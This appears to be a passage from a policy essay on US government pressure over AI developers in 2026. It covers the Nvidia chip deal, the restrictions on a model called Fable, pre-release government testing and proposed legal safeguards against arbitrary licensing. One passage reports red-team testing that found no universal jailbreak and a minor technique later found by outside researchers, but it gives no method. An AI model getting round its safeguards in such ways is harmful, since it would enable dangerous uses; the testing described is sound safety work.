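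A government can use its power over AI to raise money as well as to protect the public. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia, which makes the chips that most frontier developers use, that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. The administration cited the risk that the chips would be used in Chinese supercomputers. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that licences would be granted. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and said he had first asked for 20%. Critics said the deal put a price on national security and might amount to an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

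Trump took credit for the board's decision, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted to do" (Boyle, Green and Trentmann, *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or powerful backers*). He also said that the directors had asked for national security assurances and that his administration had supplied them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*. The investigation was still open. The New York Times reported that Trump acted despite the concerns of his own security agencies (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief*, 2026).

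Nvidia depends on the government's goodwill because the Commerce Department decides which chips it may sell to China. Records released by a House committee chairman show that by May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, Lau and colleagues write. A month later the same department stopped Canadians from using Fable. Chips and hacking tools pose different risks, but it is hard to see a consistent view of national security behind both decisions.

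The episode bears on the argument about trusting leaders because replacing an untrustworthy executive is the main alternative to regulating the company. The board lost its chief executive over a scandal, decided not to take him back, and then gave way to the president. Nvidia does not build frontier models on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, but the method was not specific to chip companies.

This evidence concerns only one administration, while a statute could last for decades. Earlier presidents did not call boards on behalf of a favourite executive in this way, or at least did not say so publicly. Still, lawmakers have to assume that some future president will be no more scrupulous than this one.

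### What government testers know

Honest officials could still block the wrong models if they did not understand them. The main American testing body, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute. Britain began its programme with £100 million in 2023, while Congress allowed up to $10 million to start the American one in 2024.

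Both depend on developers for access. Before releasing Fable, Anthropic worked with the American government, the British institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. After the export controls, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", by Anthropic's account.

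If that account is right, the Commerce Department restricted a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. Either nobody asked them first or somebody overruled them. More money for testing would not solve that problem, because no rule connected the testers' findings to the decision. Hoefer makes the same point about CAISI, which already evaluates models before release but has no published standard for which results should lead to which restrictions.

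Hoefer describes two standards the government could choose. It could restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something existing tools do not, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive ability. On Anthropic's evidence, Fable would probably have met the first standard and failed the second, as nearly every frontier model would. The first is fairer but requires officials to know what every other model in the world can do. Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second because it is easier to administer. The second also has a decent argument for it, since a government that waits for proof of a new ability may act too late to contain it.

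Government testers also rely on the developers whose models they test. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI examined GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised to provide government evaluators with staff and computing power. This help probably improves the tests, but a developer could slow an awkward investigation by sending fewer people.

Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, told Chalfant that it is a "dangerous fantasy" to think officials can write good rules while keeping the industry at a distance. His group's allies spend millions to get light rules, so he has an interest in saying this. But Vivek Chilukuri, who wants government to act urgently, agrees that government needs the companies' knowledge more than ever. Even Jeff Hauser, who opposes letting companies write the rules, wants officials to collect information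 from them, so the three disagree less than it first appears.

Koonin is more pessimistic. He doubts that any safety test before release would work well, because the risks are too varied, people can use a model in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast. The summer's events partly support him, since weeks of testing before the launch apparently missed a technique that Amazon's researchers reported within days of the launch. However, that technique turned out to be minor, and the tests did establish that nobody had found a serious one.

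### Pressure that nobody can appeal

Some people want Congress to regulate AI because they distrust the administration. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, says the United States already has an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules" (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor licensing regime". Officials have published no criteria and offer no appeal, so they can let one company into the market and keep another out without having to justify it.

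Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's label because it was a formal decision under a statute, with a record that a judge could read. The customer who sued over Fable at least had a letter to challenge. OpenAI had only a request that it had agreed to, which a court can hardly overturn. Nvidia's shareholders have even weaker legal grounds for complaint, since their own directors voted.

Anthropic has drawn the same conclusion. Although it suffered more from the government in 2026 than any other developer, it wants government to be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

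Opponents reply that a statute would give the same officials more power over AI developers. Hegseth lost under the narrower of the Pentagon's two laws and won under the broader one, which supports their argument because it shows that a law can make an unfair decision harder to challenge. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If officials had held a general power to block models in February, they could have threatened Anthropic's whole business instead of its government contracts.

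Which side is right depends on how much harm a bad president could do without the new law. In the invented example of good and bad leaders, a rule that worked as intended produced a net gain of 7.6. Suppose a president who misused the rule would cause harm of 30.

| Harm the president could do anyway | Harm the law adds | Chance of misuse above which the law is not worth having |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 25% |
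| 10 | 20 | 38% |
| 20 | 10 | 76% |

The top row is hard to believe after 2026, when an administration with no AI statute took two models off the market and controlled who could buy a third. But it gave way within weeks each time, perhaps because it knew its legal position was weak. A clear legal power to block models might have let it hold out longer, so the bottom row is probably too optimistic. The table also leaves out a possible benefit of legislation. A statute that forbade informal restrictions would reduce the harm a president could do, if the courts enforced it.

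### Safeguards, and where they have failed

A law can limit the grounds for blocking a model, as Anthropic proposes with its list of four risks, so that a judge can check an official's reasons against them. This worked in California, where a law about sabotage did not fit a dispute over contract terms. It failed in Washington because the Pentagon had another law available. Narrow grounds in an AI statute would be equally easy to avoid if officials could still use export controls to block models. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by making one official responsible for imminent catastrophic risks, but an administration could say it was acting for a different reason.

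Published reasons let outsiders check the facts. If the Commerce Department had explained its worry about Fable on June 12, independent researchers could have tested whether weaker models could do the same things, and nobody would have had to rely on Anthropic's word. Secrecy is sometimes necessary, though, because a full explanation might teach people how to attack. Trump's June order imposes a lot of secrecy by making the government's assessment of models' hacking abilities a classified process, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A reasonable compromise would be to publish the standard and the conclusion, and show the rest to the company and a judge.

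Courts are slow. Anthropic won in California six months after Trump's order, and the restrictions on Fable ended after 18 days, before a lawsuit could have achieved much. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, which is why the appeals court in Washington settled ambiguities in the 2018 law in the government's favour. The FRONTIER Act would provide a quick hearing before a judge, which would better suit a market in which a few weeks matter.

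Another safeguard is to give the decision to a board whose members the president cannot easily dismiss, but this has become less reliable. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would give the work to a body outside government, modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it and federal officials would oversee it, Axios reports. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. This would keep a president at more of a distance, but the reviewers would depend on the companies' money. Being outside government may also not protect them from presidential pressure, since it did not protect Nvidia's directors.

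Expiry dates make officials justify a power again. Congress attached them to 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The record is worse when the official who uses a power can also renew it. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce renew a 90-day order against a model after making a new finding, so the quality of that finding and a judge's willingness to examine it would matter more than the 90-day limit.

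Several jurisdictions can also regulate the same companies. If a president protects a favoured developer, California can still sue it and the European Commission can still fine it. This is a good defence against leniency as long as the other governments don't back down, as Utah's did. It does not protect against a government that is too harsh, because permission from Brussels does not help a company that Washington has ordered to shut down a model. Altman's proposal for an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would weaken the defence against leniency if countries came to rely on the forum's certificates instead of their own judgement.

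### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans have little confidence in either the government or companies to handle AI well. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The two questions concern different tasks, so the small gap does not mean that people trust companies more.

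The survey predates Trump's return to office and everything described here, and opinions may well have changed. Pew also found that 58% of people worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Many of the people who doubted that the government could regulate AI well must therefore still have wanted it to do more.
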